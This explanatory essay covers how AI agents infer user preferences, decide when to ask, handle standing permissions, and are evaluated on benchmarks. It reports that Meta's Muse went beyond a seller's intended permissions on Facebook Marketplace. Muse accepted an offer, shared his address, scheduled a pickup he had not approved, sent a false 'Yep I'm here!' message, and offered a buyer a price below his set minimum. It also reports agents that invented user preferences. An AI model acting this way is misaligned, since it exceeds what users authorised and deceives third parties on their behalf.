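In both cases the traveller has agreed to the €90 flight, but the first answer leaves a 10% chance of error and the second leaves 1.5%. The difference comes from the likelihood ratios. Someone who wants the cheapest fare is 2.45 times as likely to say yes as someone who doesn't (0.98 / 0.40), but 19 times as likely to pick the cheapest fare when given a neutral choice (0.95 / 0.05).

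The worth of a yes depends mostly on how many people say it when they shouldn't:

| Share of people who don't want the cheapest fare but still say yes | Chance that a yes is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 98% | 78% |

In the last row, the agent learns nothing from a yes, because everyone is equally likely to say it.

If a wrong ticket costs €120 to fix, the expected loss without asking is €26.40. Averaged over both possible answers, the leading question reduces this to about €12.40 and the neutral choice reduces it to €6. Both reductions are worth more than the €2 of attention each question takes. However, the agent needs to be 98.3% sure before it acts without a further question. It just passes that threshold if the traveller picks the cheapest fare from a neutral choice. If the traveller says yes to "as usual?", the agent is still below the threshold and should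 ask a better question.

Even with a neutral choice, if the traveller picks the nonstop, the chance that they really want it is only 84%, because the agent started out fairly sure of the opposite. Someone who deliberately picks the more expensive flight is probably less likely to have slipped than the 5% assumed here, but the remaining doubt is still a reason to show the price again before paying. No choice is perfectly neutral either, since people tend to pick what a system lists first, so the agent should vary the order or at least record it.

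All these rates are assumptions. The 40% could easily be 15% or 60%, and it will differ between a traveller who reads every screen and one who is boarding a bus.

### Why people approve what they don't want

#### Choice blindness

People can fail to notice that they are getting something they didn't choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps, counting those who mentioned one only afterwards. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a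 feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

The same group later ran a tasting stall in a supermarket (*Magic at the Marketplace*, 2010). Shoppers picked their favourite of two jams or two teas, then unknowingly tried the other one and explained their preference. They detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

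Choosing a face or a jam had no consequences for the participants, whereas a flight has a price that people are likely to check. Someone who chose a €90 ticket would probably notice a €150 charge, but they might well miss a change of airport or the loss of their checked baggage allowance. The experiments also suggest that a traveller's explanation after the fact ("yes, I like having time to eat in Madrid") is weak evidence that they wanted the stop.

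The agent has a record of what the traveller picked, so software can compare every detail of the basket with that record before the payment page appears. The traveller's approval is then a second check, and the agent doesn't have to rely on the traveller's attention alone to catch mistakes.

#### Defaults

"As usual" also presents one answer as the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in to be donors, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate.

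The figure with no default is the baseline for judging the others. It was close to the opt-out figure, so the opt-in wording was mainly what moved people away from the choice they made when they had to decide. An agent that proposes what most people would choose anyway may therefore get much the same answers as one that asks neutrally. The risk of a misleading answer is greatest for a user whose wishes differ from the agent's guess, and the question is meant to identify those users. The donors' choices were also hypothetical, whereas a ticket purchase is real.

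#### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts may stop reading them. In a 2026 post introducing an automatic approval mode for its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue" and reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts.

That percentage doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes. Suppose users wanted 95% of the proposed actions, approved 98% of those and rejected everything else. They would approve about 93% overall, with no mistaken approvals. If they wanted only 70% of the actions and again approved 98% of those, a 93% approval rate would mean that they had also approved about 81% of the actions they didn't want. Telling these cases apart requires finding out which actions users wanted.

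Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can work for programmers who see the code as it changes, but it works less well for someone who asks an agent to book a flight so that they can do something else.

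People also have trouble understanding what they are approving. Felt and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to Android's permission screens while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions allowed. Phone makers have since redesigned those screens. Agents' permissions are probably harder to understand, because an agent can combine them in ways that nobody planned.

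According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives said that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests by reflex, which can make an agent less safe. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. This is a reasonable response to approval fatigue, but users may end up authorizing many later actions with one early tap on "allow".

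### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day as an experiment. One listing was for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he asked Muse to deal with inquiries, gave it his building's address as the pickup location, and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages so that Muse could reply without asking him each time. He thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

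Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on what Robb later called a "lowball price", sent the address and arranged a pickup. Robb was out. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from a screenshot of Muse's own account of the evening:

- At about 9:15pm, the buyer reached the building and began sending messages.
- At 9:27pm, an automatic reply from Robb's account told the buyer "Yep I'm here!"
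- At 9:38pm, the buyer left without the keyboard, and then gave Robb a negative rating.

The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which fits these times. Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened. It wrote that the false reply was "on me" and that it had already apologized to the buyer on Robb's behalf and proposed a new date. Robb replied that Muse must always ask him before arranging a pickup.

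#### Meta's response

David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote publicly that Meta had consistently found in similar reports that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that Singleton's remark concerned earlier cases, and that Robb's screenshots alone couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

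The investigation settled part of this. After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that the "Allow Always" setting covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton reported "no breach of privacy controls". Robb also said Meta plans to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

The two sides now seem to agree about which setting was on, but not about what it should have allowed. Singleton's finding means that Muse stayed within its controls, which is compatible with Robb's complaint that those controls let an agent invite a stranger to his building. The accounts also differ slightly on where the address came from, since Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, writes that Robb had shared it on his Marketplace profile.

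In a separate mistake, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error when the Associated Press asked about it. This mistake is easier to classify because Muse failed to follow a clear instruction, so a better permission prompt would not have helped.

#### How two permissions became a third

Robb had given Muse permission to send Marketplace messages without asking and to use his address for pickups. Muse inferred from these two permissions that it could also accept an offer for the keyboard and tell a particular buyer to come that evening.

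Robb had allowed Muse to send messages and took this to cover only answers to questions. But people can use messages to say that an item is still available, agree to a price, reveal where they live or invite someone over. The step looks harmless if the software checks only the type of action, because everything Muse did was a message. No setting could have made "Yep I'm here!" true either, since permission to send messages isn't evidence of where the sender is.

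The same thing could happen with the flight. Suppose the traveller has let the agent use a stored card for travel, and has separately said that they like to stay near the old town in Lisbon. The agent could combine the two and pay for a hotel when the traveller had asked only for a flight. Both the permission and the preference would be genuine, and the traveller might like the hotel, but they might have planned to stay with a cousin.

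A designer can prevent this by requiring separate permission for each action with a new kind of effect. Sending an answer, disclosing an address, agreeing to a price and arranging a meeting would each need their own permission, even if the agent does all of them by message. Waghmare and Sufi's system partly does this, because by default it asks for approval before an agent sends anything to outsiders.

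One seller's experience doesn't show how often agents misread permissions. Robb was testing the product in its first month, and people publicize failures more than smooth sales. Still, Singleton mentioned similar reports, which suggests that Muse's actions had surprised other users too.

### Limits on standing permissions

A standing permission saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, which matters if their answers get worse as they tire. But the user grants it before knowing which actions it will cover.

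According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user of the browser extension can approve one action at a time or choose to "always allow" actions on a particular website. Even with "always allow" on, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorization. Such a rule might have stopped Muse before it sent Robb's address, if the system had treated the address as sensitive, but it wouldn't clearly have stopped Muse from accepting the price.

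Axios reports that Muse users can also limit permissions to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time, and can grant read and write access separately. Robb wanted help for a day but chose a setting with "always" in its name. A prompt could have made the narrower choice just as easy: "Until midnight, Muse can answer buyers' questions. May it also accept offers above a price you set? Share your address? Agree pickup times?" Leaving the last three off would mean a few extra messages for the seller and probably a slower sale.

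#### Predicting what a user would allow

An agent might also learn which permissions a person tends to give. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other matters. Participants often allowed either more or less sharing than necessary, but their decisions were consistent within a given kind of situation and often resembled other people's.

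The researchers then combined a language model with a method that draws on the decisions of similar users. The combined system predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy, and 94.4% on its most confident predictions. With no history from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%. Including the user's decisions from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy by 10.8%.

These are good predictions, but at 85.1% accuracy about one decision in seven is wrong. Predicting that someone would agree is also different from getting their agreement. Muse might reasonably have predicted that a person selling a keyboard would want to meet the buyer. If the agent predicts a refusal, it can hold back the data and let the user overrule it; the usual drawback is a delay. If it predicts approval for something it can't undo, it should still ask. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing, so their figures don't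 show how well the method would predict permission to buy something or arrange a visit.

### What to write down after an answer

Suppose the traveller looks at the two fares and says "nonstop, this time". An agent that stores only "prefers nonstop" has lost most of what it was told. A fuller entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question shown | One stop for €90 or nonstop for €150, with the one-stop listed first |
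| Answer | "Nonstop, this time" |
| Source | Stated by the traveller in the chat, 3 February |
| Preference | Chose to pay €60 extra to avoid the stop |
| Preference applies to | This trip to Lisbon |
| Permission | Buy one nonstop ticket for this trip, for up to €150 |
| Permission ends | After the purchase, or at midnight on 4 February |
| Effect on older entries | Sets aside "takes the cheapest fare" for this trip only |

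The entry should include the question as well as the answer, because an agent that reads only "approved" a year later can't tell whether the user said yes to "as usual?" or chose freely between two fares. As the calculation above showed, these two answers provide different amounts of evidence about what the user wants.

The agent should also record the source of each preference. If it had guessed that the traveller wanted the nonstop flight, and nobody objected, the entry should read "inferred" and list the evidence. Otherwise the guess can be mistaken for a stated wish once it is copied from one summary to the next. For a stated preference, the agent should record whether the statement came from the traveller or from a document that somebody else could have edited.

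Preference and permission get separate fields because they expire differently. An old preference is still weak evidence, so the agent can keep using it with less confidence, but an expired permission gives the agent no authority to act, so it has to ask again. If the nonstop fare rises to €170 overnight, the traveller may still want the flight, but nobody has approved the extra €20, so the agent should ask for approval of the new price.

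#### Signed mandates

Payment companies are building a stricter version of the permission fields. Forkast (2026) lists competing systems from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and an effort begun in April 2026 by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is one such system. It uses *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. When the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and the price. When they want the agent to buy something later, they sign an intent mandate that describes the purchase in ordinary language. The intent mandate can also list the permitted shops, require the purchase to be refundable, set an expiry time and specify whether the user must still confirm the final basket.

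Anyone who receives a mandate can check its signature, which stops matching if somebody alters the document. So an agent can't change a limit of €150 to €250 without detection, and a traveller who disputes a charge can point to what they signed. This would help with mistakes like the $100 discount, where the user had set a number and software could have compared the offer with it.

A signature doesn't show that the traveller read the mandate or wanted what it describes. Someone who taps through "Book the cheapest, as usual?" can produce a valid cart mandate for the wrong ticket. An intent mandate for "a convenient flight to Lisbon" is as open to interpretation as the same words in a chat. Mandates also cover only payments, and the keyboard buyer's wasted trip didn't involve a payment. An agent needs a similar record when it discloses an address or accepts an invitation, even though no bank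 will ask for it.

### Correcting what the agent has stored

If the agent has stored "prefers cheap flights" and the traveller says this is wrong, deleting the line may not be enough. The seven confirmation emails are still in the inbox, so the next time the agent reads them it will probably draw the same conclusion, and the traveller will have to correct it again.

The agent should therefore store the correction with the evidence: "The traveller says these bookings reflect a past budget. Don't infer a preference about stops from them." When entries conflict, the agent can let a statement from the user override an inference about the same matter, and a newer statement override an older one. A statement about one trip can override a general preference, but only for that trip.

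These rules shouldn't make a statement permanent. If the traveller says "nonstop from now on" and then books connecting flights on the next four trips, either something has changed or the statement was more of a hope. The agent shouldn't quietly go back to its old inference, because the traveller explicitly rejected it. It could mention the four bookings and ask which rule to follow.

#### Which inferences people accept

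Monteiro and colleagues studied 18 ChatGPT users and found that some wanted the model's inferences about them corrected, while others accepted the inferences but wanted to limit who could use them. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were, on average, fairly comfortable with them (4.0 out of 5).

Participants rated 166 conclusions accurate but considered 23 of them of little use for the system to know. The most common objection was that information had moved from one part of life to another. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Others couldn't see what a conclusion was for. A flight agent could meet both objections if it explained a suggestion by citing something it had read in messages about a divorce.

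Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that surprised them, rating these 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for conclusions they found intrusive but expected. Agents might therefore be able to make some inferences more acceptable by showing where they came from. The study can't establish this, because it compared different conclusions and didn't test the same one with and without an explanation. The intrusive but expected group also contained only 12 conclusions.

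When a conclusion was wrong, participants wanted to be able to say so. One complained that the system had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." An agent that records the scope of each request would be less likely to make this mistake. Some participants preferred to keep conclusions that were accurate but private and restrict how they were used, so a delete button alone would not be enough for them.

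The largest differences depended on who would use the conclusion:

| Who would use the conclusion | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Outside services that take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants were least comfortable with outside services that act, followed closely by advertisers. With 18 participants, the small gap between those two may be chance. They were far more comfortable with the AI company because, they said, they had chosen to deal with it and thought they were getting something in return. A traveller may be happy for their own agent to know that they dread missing connections but not want it to tell an airline, which could charge them more for the nonstop flight.

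An entry in the agent's memory therefore needs a field for who may see it, alongside its scope and expiry. The agent can ask the airline for a nonstop ticket without giving the reason. Once the agent has shared the reason, restrictions in its own memory no longer control what happens to that information. Grantham-Philips quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who says that, similarly, a user can cut off the agent's own access to a credit card, but there is "no taking back" the transactions it has already read. For example, OpenAI lets users stop its dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but a user who wants to delete what a dot received earlier has to request that separately.

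## Testing how well an agent infers and asks

Since late 2025, researchers have published several tests of whether an agent can work out what a user left unsaid, and whether it asks when it can't. Agents score much lower on these than on tasks where the user specifies everything. The tests count different things as errors, so a score is of little use to someone choosing an agent unless they know how the test works.

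### Filling in a request from the record

In *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) tested agents on 105 live websites. They used GPT-4o to invent 50 users, each with a year of searches, site visits, purchases, bookings and reviews that reflect the user's preferences without stating them. Each task came in three versions. In the clearest version of one task, the user names a website and asks for a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville. A vaguer version leaves out the website. The vaguest refers only to the user's usual area, preferred gender of doctor and preferred site, without saying what they are.

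On the vaguest requests, agents never succeeded without the history, and the best succeeded 13% of the time with it. The models, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, are now old and also had trouble using websites. Even on requests that spelled everything out, the three best averaged only 24%, compared with 8% on the vaguest.

The test therefore scores understanding and execution separately. One agent using Llama 3.3 scored 0.68 out of 1 for finding and applying the user's preferences but 0.20 for carrying out the task. One using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49 and 0.40. Both completed 2% of the tasks, so the success rate alone would not show that the Llama agent understood users better.

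A correct result can also be a lucky guess. When the judging model saw only an agent's final step, it agreed with human reviewers 46% of the time about which of two runs handled preferences better. When it could also read the agent's reasoning and the history the agent had looked up, it agreed 88% of the time. The reasoning can reveal that an agent invented a preference, as in one run where the agent filtered for ratings of four stars and up as if the user always did so, though the history contained no such preference.

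In Persona2Web, the agent has no user to ask. Without the user's history, one of the two agent programs filled in the missing details with random or generic values, while the other asked for clarification and stopped. Both scored zero, but most users would much rather have the one that stopped.

*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 480 tasks involving a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. Gemini 3 Pro completed 7.7% of the tasks with no history and 15.6% with records of the user's earlier browsing, the best result of any model with those records. When told the relevant preference, it completed 82.9%. The records did contain the preferences, since two people who looked through 60 of them identified the right one 86% of the time. However, the agent saw only a small model's summaries of two earlier sessions, which a search had selected. The 15.6% therefore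 reflects the whole system and may understate Gemini's ability.

### Applying a preference to something new

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, tested whether a model can fill in a missing setting when it uses a software tool, such as the cabin class in a flight search. Their 4,695 test cases are of three kinds:

- **Recall.** The right setting appears several times in the user's history.
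- **Induction.** It appears once, so the model has to check whether other choices support it.
- **Transfer.** It never appears. The model has to infer economy class from, for example, a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact rental car.

The table gives average scores for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on requests that came with no other conversation. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model leaves out a setting or fills in a wrong one.

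| What the model received | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Messages similar to the request | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 41 | 37 | 16 |
| LangMem | 45 | 43 | 17 |
| A-MEM | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| PREFINE | 78 | 72 | 32 |

On average, simple retrieval and two of the memory systems, Mem0 and LangMem, did worse than giving the model the full history. This is probably because a request to book a flight doesn't resemble a message about a cheap restaurant, so a search for similar messages misses the relevant evidence. Storing separate facts doesn't help much if nothing connects them. When the request came with the start of the current conversation, the same systems did slightly better than the full history, so the problem seems to be limited to requests without that context.

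PREFINE is the researchers' own method. After each session, a model writes a general hypothesis about the user, such as that they choose low-cost options, and checks it against the whole record before storing it. In a comparison using three of the models, the average score on bare requests was 58 with the check and 13 when the model kept revising its hypothesis without checking it.

A high transfer score may not always be good. The test treats economy class as the right answer for anyone whose other choices are mostly cheap, so it would mark an agent wrong for booking business class for someone who saves on restaurants to afford it. An agent that does well on transfer might buy the one-stop ticket to Lisbon because the traveller eats cheap lunches. Dabas and colleagues treated a very similar inference, from cheap holidays to how someone spends money in general, as an error.

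### Finding out by asking

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can discover a user's preferences in conversation. GPT-4o played a user with up to three hidden preferences who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. After every exchange the assistant gave an answer, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether that answer met all the preferences. The four assistants were small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

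Success ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked broad questions and learned about this preference from its third question. Qwen2.5 asked about regional cuisines, dishes and festivals, and didn't learn about it until its fifth. Asking good questions wasn't enough, because the most common errors were failing to apply a preference the model had already discovered and applying it only partly.

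In another version, the assistant showed the user a draft summary with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%. This supports showing users a preview, though the researchers doubt that real users would be so forthcoming.

The conversation ends as soon as the judge finds that an answer meets every preference. The test therefore measures whether a model can ask good questions, but not whether it can decide when to stop asking, which a real agent must do without a judge.

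### Asking too much and too little

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested the decision itself. Suppose an agent has only partial information about someone's preferences. Let p be any complete ranking of the options that fits this information, and Γ(p) the set of actions that would be acceptable under that ranking. The actions that are acceptable whatever the person's full preferences turn out to be are

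R = ⋂<sub>p</sub> Γ(p).

If R contains an action, the agent should take it. If R is empty but every ranking has some acceptable action, the agent should ask. If no action meets the requirements under any ranking, asking about preferences can't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

For example, if the cheapest flight to Lisbon was nonstop, the agent could buy it without knowing how the traveller feels about stops. If no flight under €100 arrived in time for the wedding, the agent should suggest raising the limit.

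The researchers built 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching people. The tasks came in similar-looking pairs, in which one task called for action and the other for a question or a changed requirement. An agent that always asked would get no pair right. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly in 92.6% of the tasks and 85.6% of the pairs. It mostly erred on tasks where it should have acted, getting 303 of those 2,160 wrong (14%) but only 18 of the other 2,160 (under 1%). Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with error rates of 22% and 4%.

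On half of the tasks, the researchers specified exactly what an answer should contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible ranking. This raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%. But the test leaves out probabilities and costs, so the correct answer is to ask even if one ranking is 99% likely and a mistake would cost €5. Under the value-of-information rule, the agent should act in that case.

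#### Agents that don't notice what is missing

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. It gave agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events from the life of one invented user. Each missing detail was either inferable from the record or known only to the user. If the user asks for a table at the usual restaurant tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in the record but has to ask for the time and the number of people.

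The researchers measured how many of the details known only to the user the agent asked about, and how many of its requests for information were necessary:

| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Needed details it asked about | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 16% | 75% |
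| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 54% | 85% | 43% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required operations, so most of its failures came from getting details wrong. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed, while others never noticed. For example, an agent booking a round trip treated the dates as settled and kept the ones the app had filled in. Telling Sonnet to look for ambiguities before starting made it ask about most of what it needed, but more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

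More history helped agents infer preferences up to a point, but didn't help them notice what they couldn't know. The share of needed details that Qwen3.8-27B asked about fell from 34% to 21% as it received more history.

The two tests probably gave different results because they present the uncertainty differently. Li and colleagues set out the problem in full and offered asking as one of the possible answers. On the simulated phone, the agent had to notice mid-task that something was undecided. When the obstacle was obvious, because the user's preferred option had become unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions. A system like REVOIR, which did well on household tasks with about two questions per task, may avoid this weakness because it draws up possible questions before it acts.

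Newer models ask more often, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked one in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% about something the user had already said.

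### The trouble with simulated users

In most of these tests, researchers choose a preference, generate a record that expresses it, and often have a language model play the user. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and the researchers know the correct answer because they chose it. But this method removes many of the difficulties described in earlier sections. Simulated users don't usually share an account with a family member, change their minds halfway through, or discover what they want only when they see the price. In *Orion*, Hu, Ge and colleagues trained a shopping agent with a simulated customer who knew from the start which product was right, whereas many real customers shop to find that out.

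*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses real activity logs, which should make the records more lifelike. But its questions are still generated, and GPT-5.5 checks whether they are valid tests.

Simulated users can also make good questions look bad. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent succeeded when it didn't ask which year the user meant. When it did ask, all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed.

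#### Comparisons with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The customer service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to be polite and give all the details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

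The automatic scoring, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one, also disagreed with the people. They considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the scoring had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. Known errors in the test may explain some of this disagreement. The participants were playing customers with goals the researchers had given them, so even this study didn't test the agent on what people wanted for themselves.

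Tests with simulated users can also understate how well an agent does with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied some of the same shopping tasks. With Americans, an agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. It succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a test with one simulated user would not have revealed. The same agent's score also varied between 67% and 76% depending on which model played the customer.

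*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that, in an online study of a personalized research assistant, real users revealed errors that language-model judges had missed. Simulations are still useful for comparing many agents quickly. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order as in the simulation.

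### Acceptance, repeat use and complaints

Companies with real users can measure how often people accept an agent's proposals, how often they come back, and how often they complain, but none of these figures shows how often the agent was right.

Acceptance depends heavily on how the agent asks. At the rates assumed earlier, 85% of travellers say yes to "Book the cheapest, as usual?", and about 9 in 100 approve the wrong ticket. If the designer makes the "approve" button bigger and hides the other fares, so that 98% of all travellers approve, the agent looks better on the company's dashboard. But its guesses are no more accurate, and about 22 in 100 travellers now approve the wrong ticket.

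Repeat use is weak evidence that an agent serves people well, because they may keep using it to save time, or because it came with their phone or already has their card details. A traveller who never learns about the nonstop flights will still come back. The users the agent served worst are also more likely to have left, so they are underrepresented among repeat users. A simulation can't replace asking real users whether they would come back. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study, it gave much higher scores than people did for willingness to use the agent again.

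Complaint counts can make a worse agent look better, because users complain only when they notice a mistake and think complaining is worth the effort. Suppose one agent buys 22 wrong tickets in 100 and shows only the flight it picked. If a quarter of those 22 travellers find out about the better flight, and half of those who find out complain, the company gets about three complaints. A better agent buys only 10 wrong tickets in 100 but lists the alternatives, so all 10 travellers notice. If half of them complain, the company gets five complaints.

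### A better field test

A fairer test would use people's own records and plans, and find out what they want before the agent can influence them:

1. Researchers recruit people who have a real task coming up, such as a trip, and who agree to let the agent read their records.
2. Each person types a request as they normally would. Before seeing anything from the agent, they look at the available options in random order and write down which they want, how much extra they would pay for it and what they don't mind about.
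3. The agent, which can't see these answers, records its best guess, its confidence and whether it would act or ask. It stops before buying anything.
4. The researchers compare its guess with what the person wrote. The person also goes through each missing detail and says whether the request and the record already settled it.

Monteiro and colleagues showed that part of this is feasible by having participants review conclusions drawn from their own ChatGPT histories. But writing down a preference can lead people to form one they didn't have before, so researchers could give some participants the same choice again a week later. If many answer differently when nothing has changed, some of the agent's apparent errors come from inconsistent answers. If a participant had no preference between the options, researchers shouldn't count either one as wrong. They could also ask people after the trip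 whether they were glad of their choice.

#### Scoring confidence

To check calibration, the researchers sort the guesses into bands by stated confidence and count how many in each band were right. They should include guesses the agent made before asking a question. Otherwise they would see only the ones it was confident enough to act on. Here is an invented example with 200 guesses:

| Stated confidence | Average stated | Guesses | Right |
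|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 60% | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| 70–90% | 80% | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| 90–100% | 95% | 100 | 83 (83%) |
| All | 83.5% | 200 | 167 (83.5%) |

The agent looks perfectly calibrated overall because its underconfidence in the lowest band cancels out its overconfidence in the highest. The errors in the highest band matter most because the agent acts there without asking. Suppose a mistake costs €20 and a question costs €2. At 95% confidence, the agent calculates an expected loss of €1 from acting, so it acts. But if it is right only 83% of the time, the expected loss is €3.40, and it should have asked.

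Even 200 tasks can't show that an agent is reliable enough for expensive decisions. With €120 at stake, the agent should be at least 98.3% sure before it acts without asking. To be 95% confident that its guesses are that accurate, researchers would need to see about 176 correct guesses in a row, all on tasks where the agent reported being at least that sure. Ideally, these tasks would come from many different people, because ten trips by the same person tend to test the same guess ten times.

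#### Two agents with the same success rate

Agents with the same success rate can make very different mistakes. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving NFTs (a kind of digital collectible), Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks. But on the 13 tasks that required the agent to ask for clarification, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6.

To see how much such a difference could matter, suppose a quick agent and a careful agent each handle 200 bookings. In 120 of them, the request and the record are enough to tell what the traveller wants, so the agent should act. In the other 80, only the traveller knows, so the agent should ask.

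| Result | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acted correctly when the record was enough | 110 | 92 |
| Asked when only the traveller knew | 60 | 78 |
| **Correct steps** | **170 (85%)** | **170 (85%)** |
| Wrong action when the record was enough | 6 | 4 |
| Needless question | 4 | 24 |
| Missed question, lucky guess | 10 | 1 |
| Missed question, wrong guess | 10 | 1 |

A lucky guess counts as a missed question because the agent had no good reason for its choice and might guess wrong next time.

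Both agents took the correct step 85% of the time. But the quick agent would have bought 16 wrong tickets and asked 64 questions, while the careful one would have bought 5 wrong tickets and asked 102 questions. If travellers answer accurately and each question costs €2 of their attention, the totals are:

| Cost of fixing a wrong ticket | Quick agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | €2,048 | €804 |
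| €5 | €208 | €229 |

The careful agent is much cheaper when tickets are hard to change, but slightly more expensive when they are easy to change. The two agents cost the same when fixing a wrong ticket costs about €6.90. Testers should therefore publish the separate counts as well as the success rate, so people can apply their own costs. Someone who books refundable tickets and hates interruptions might reasonably choose the quick agent.
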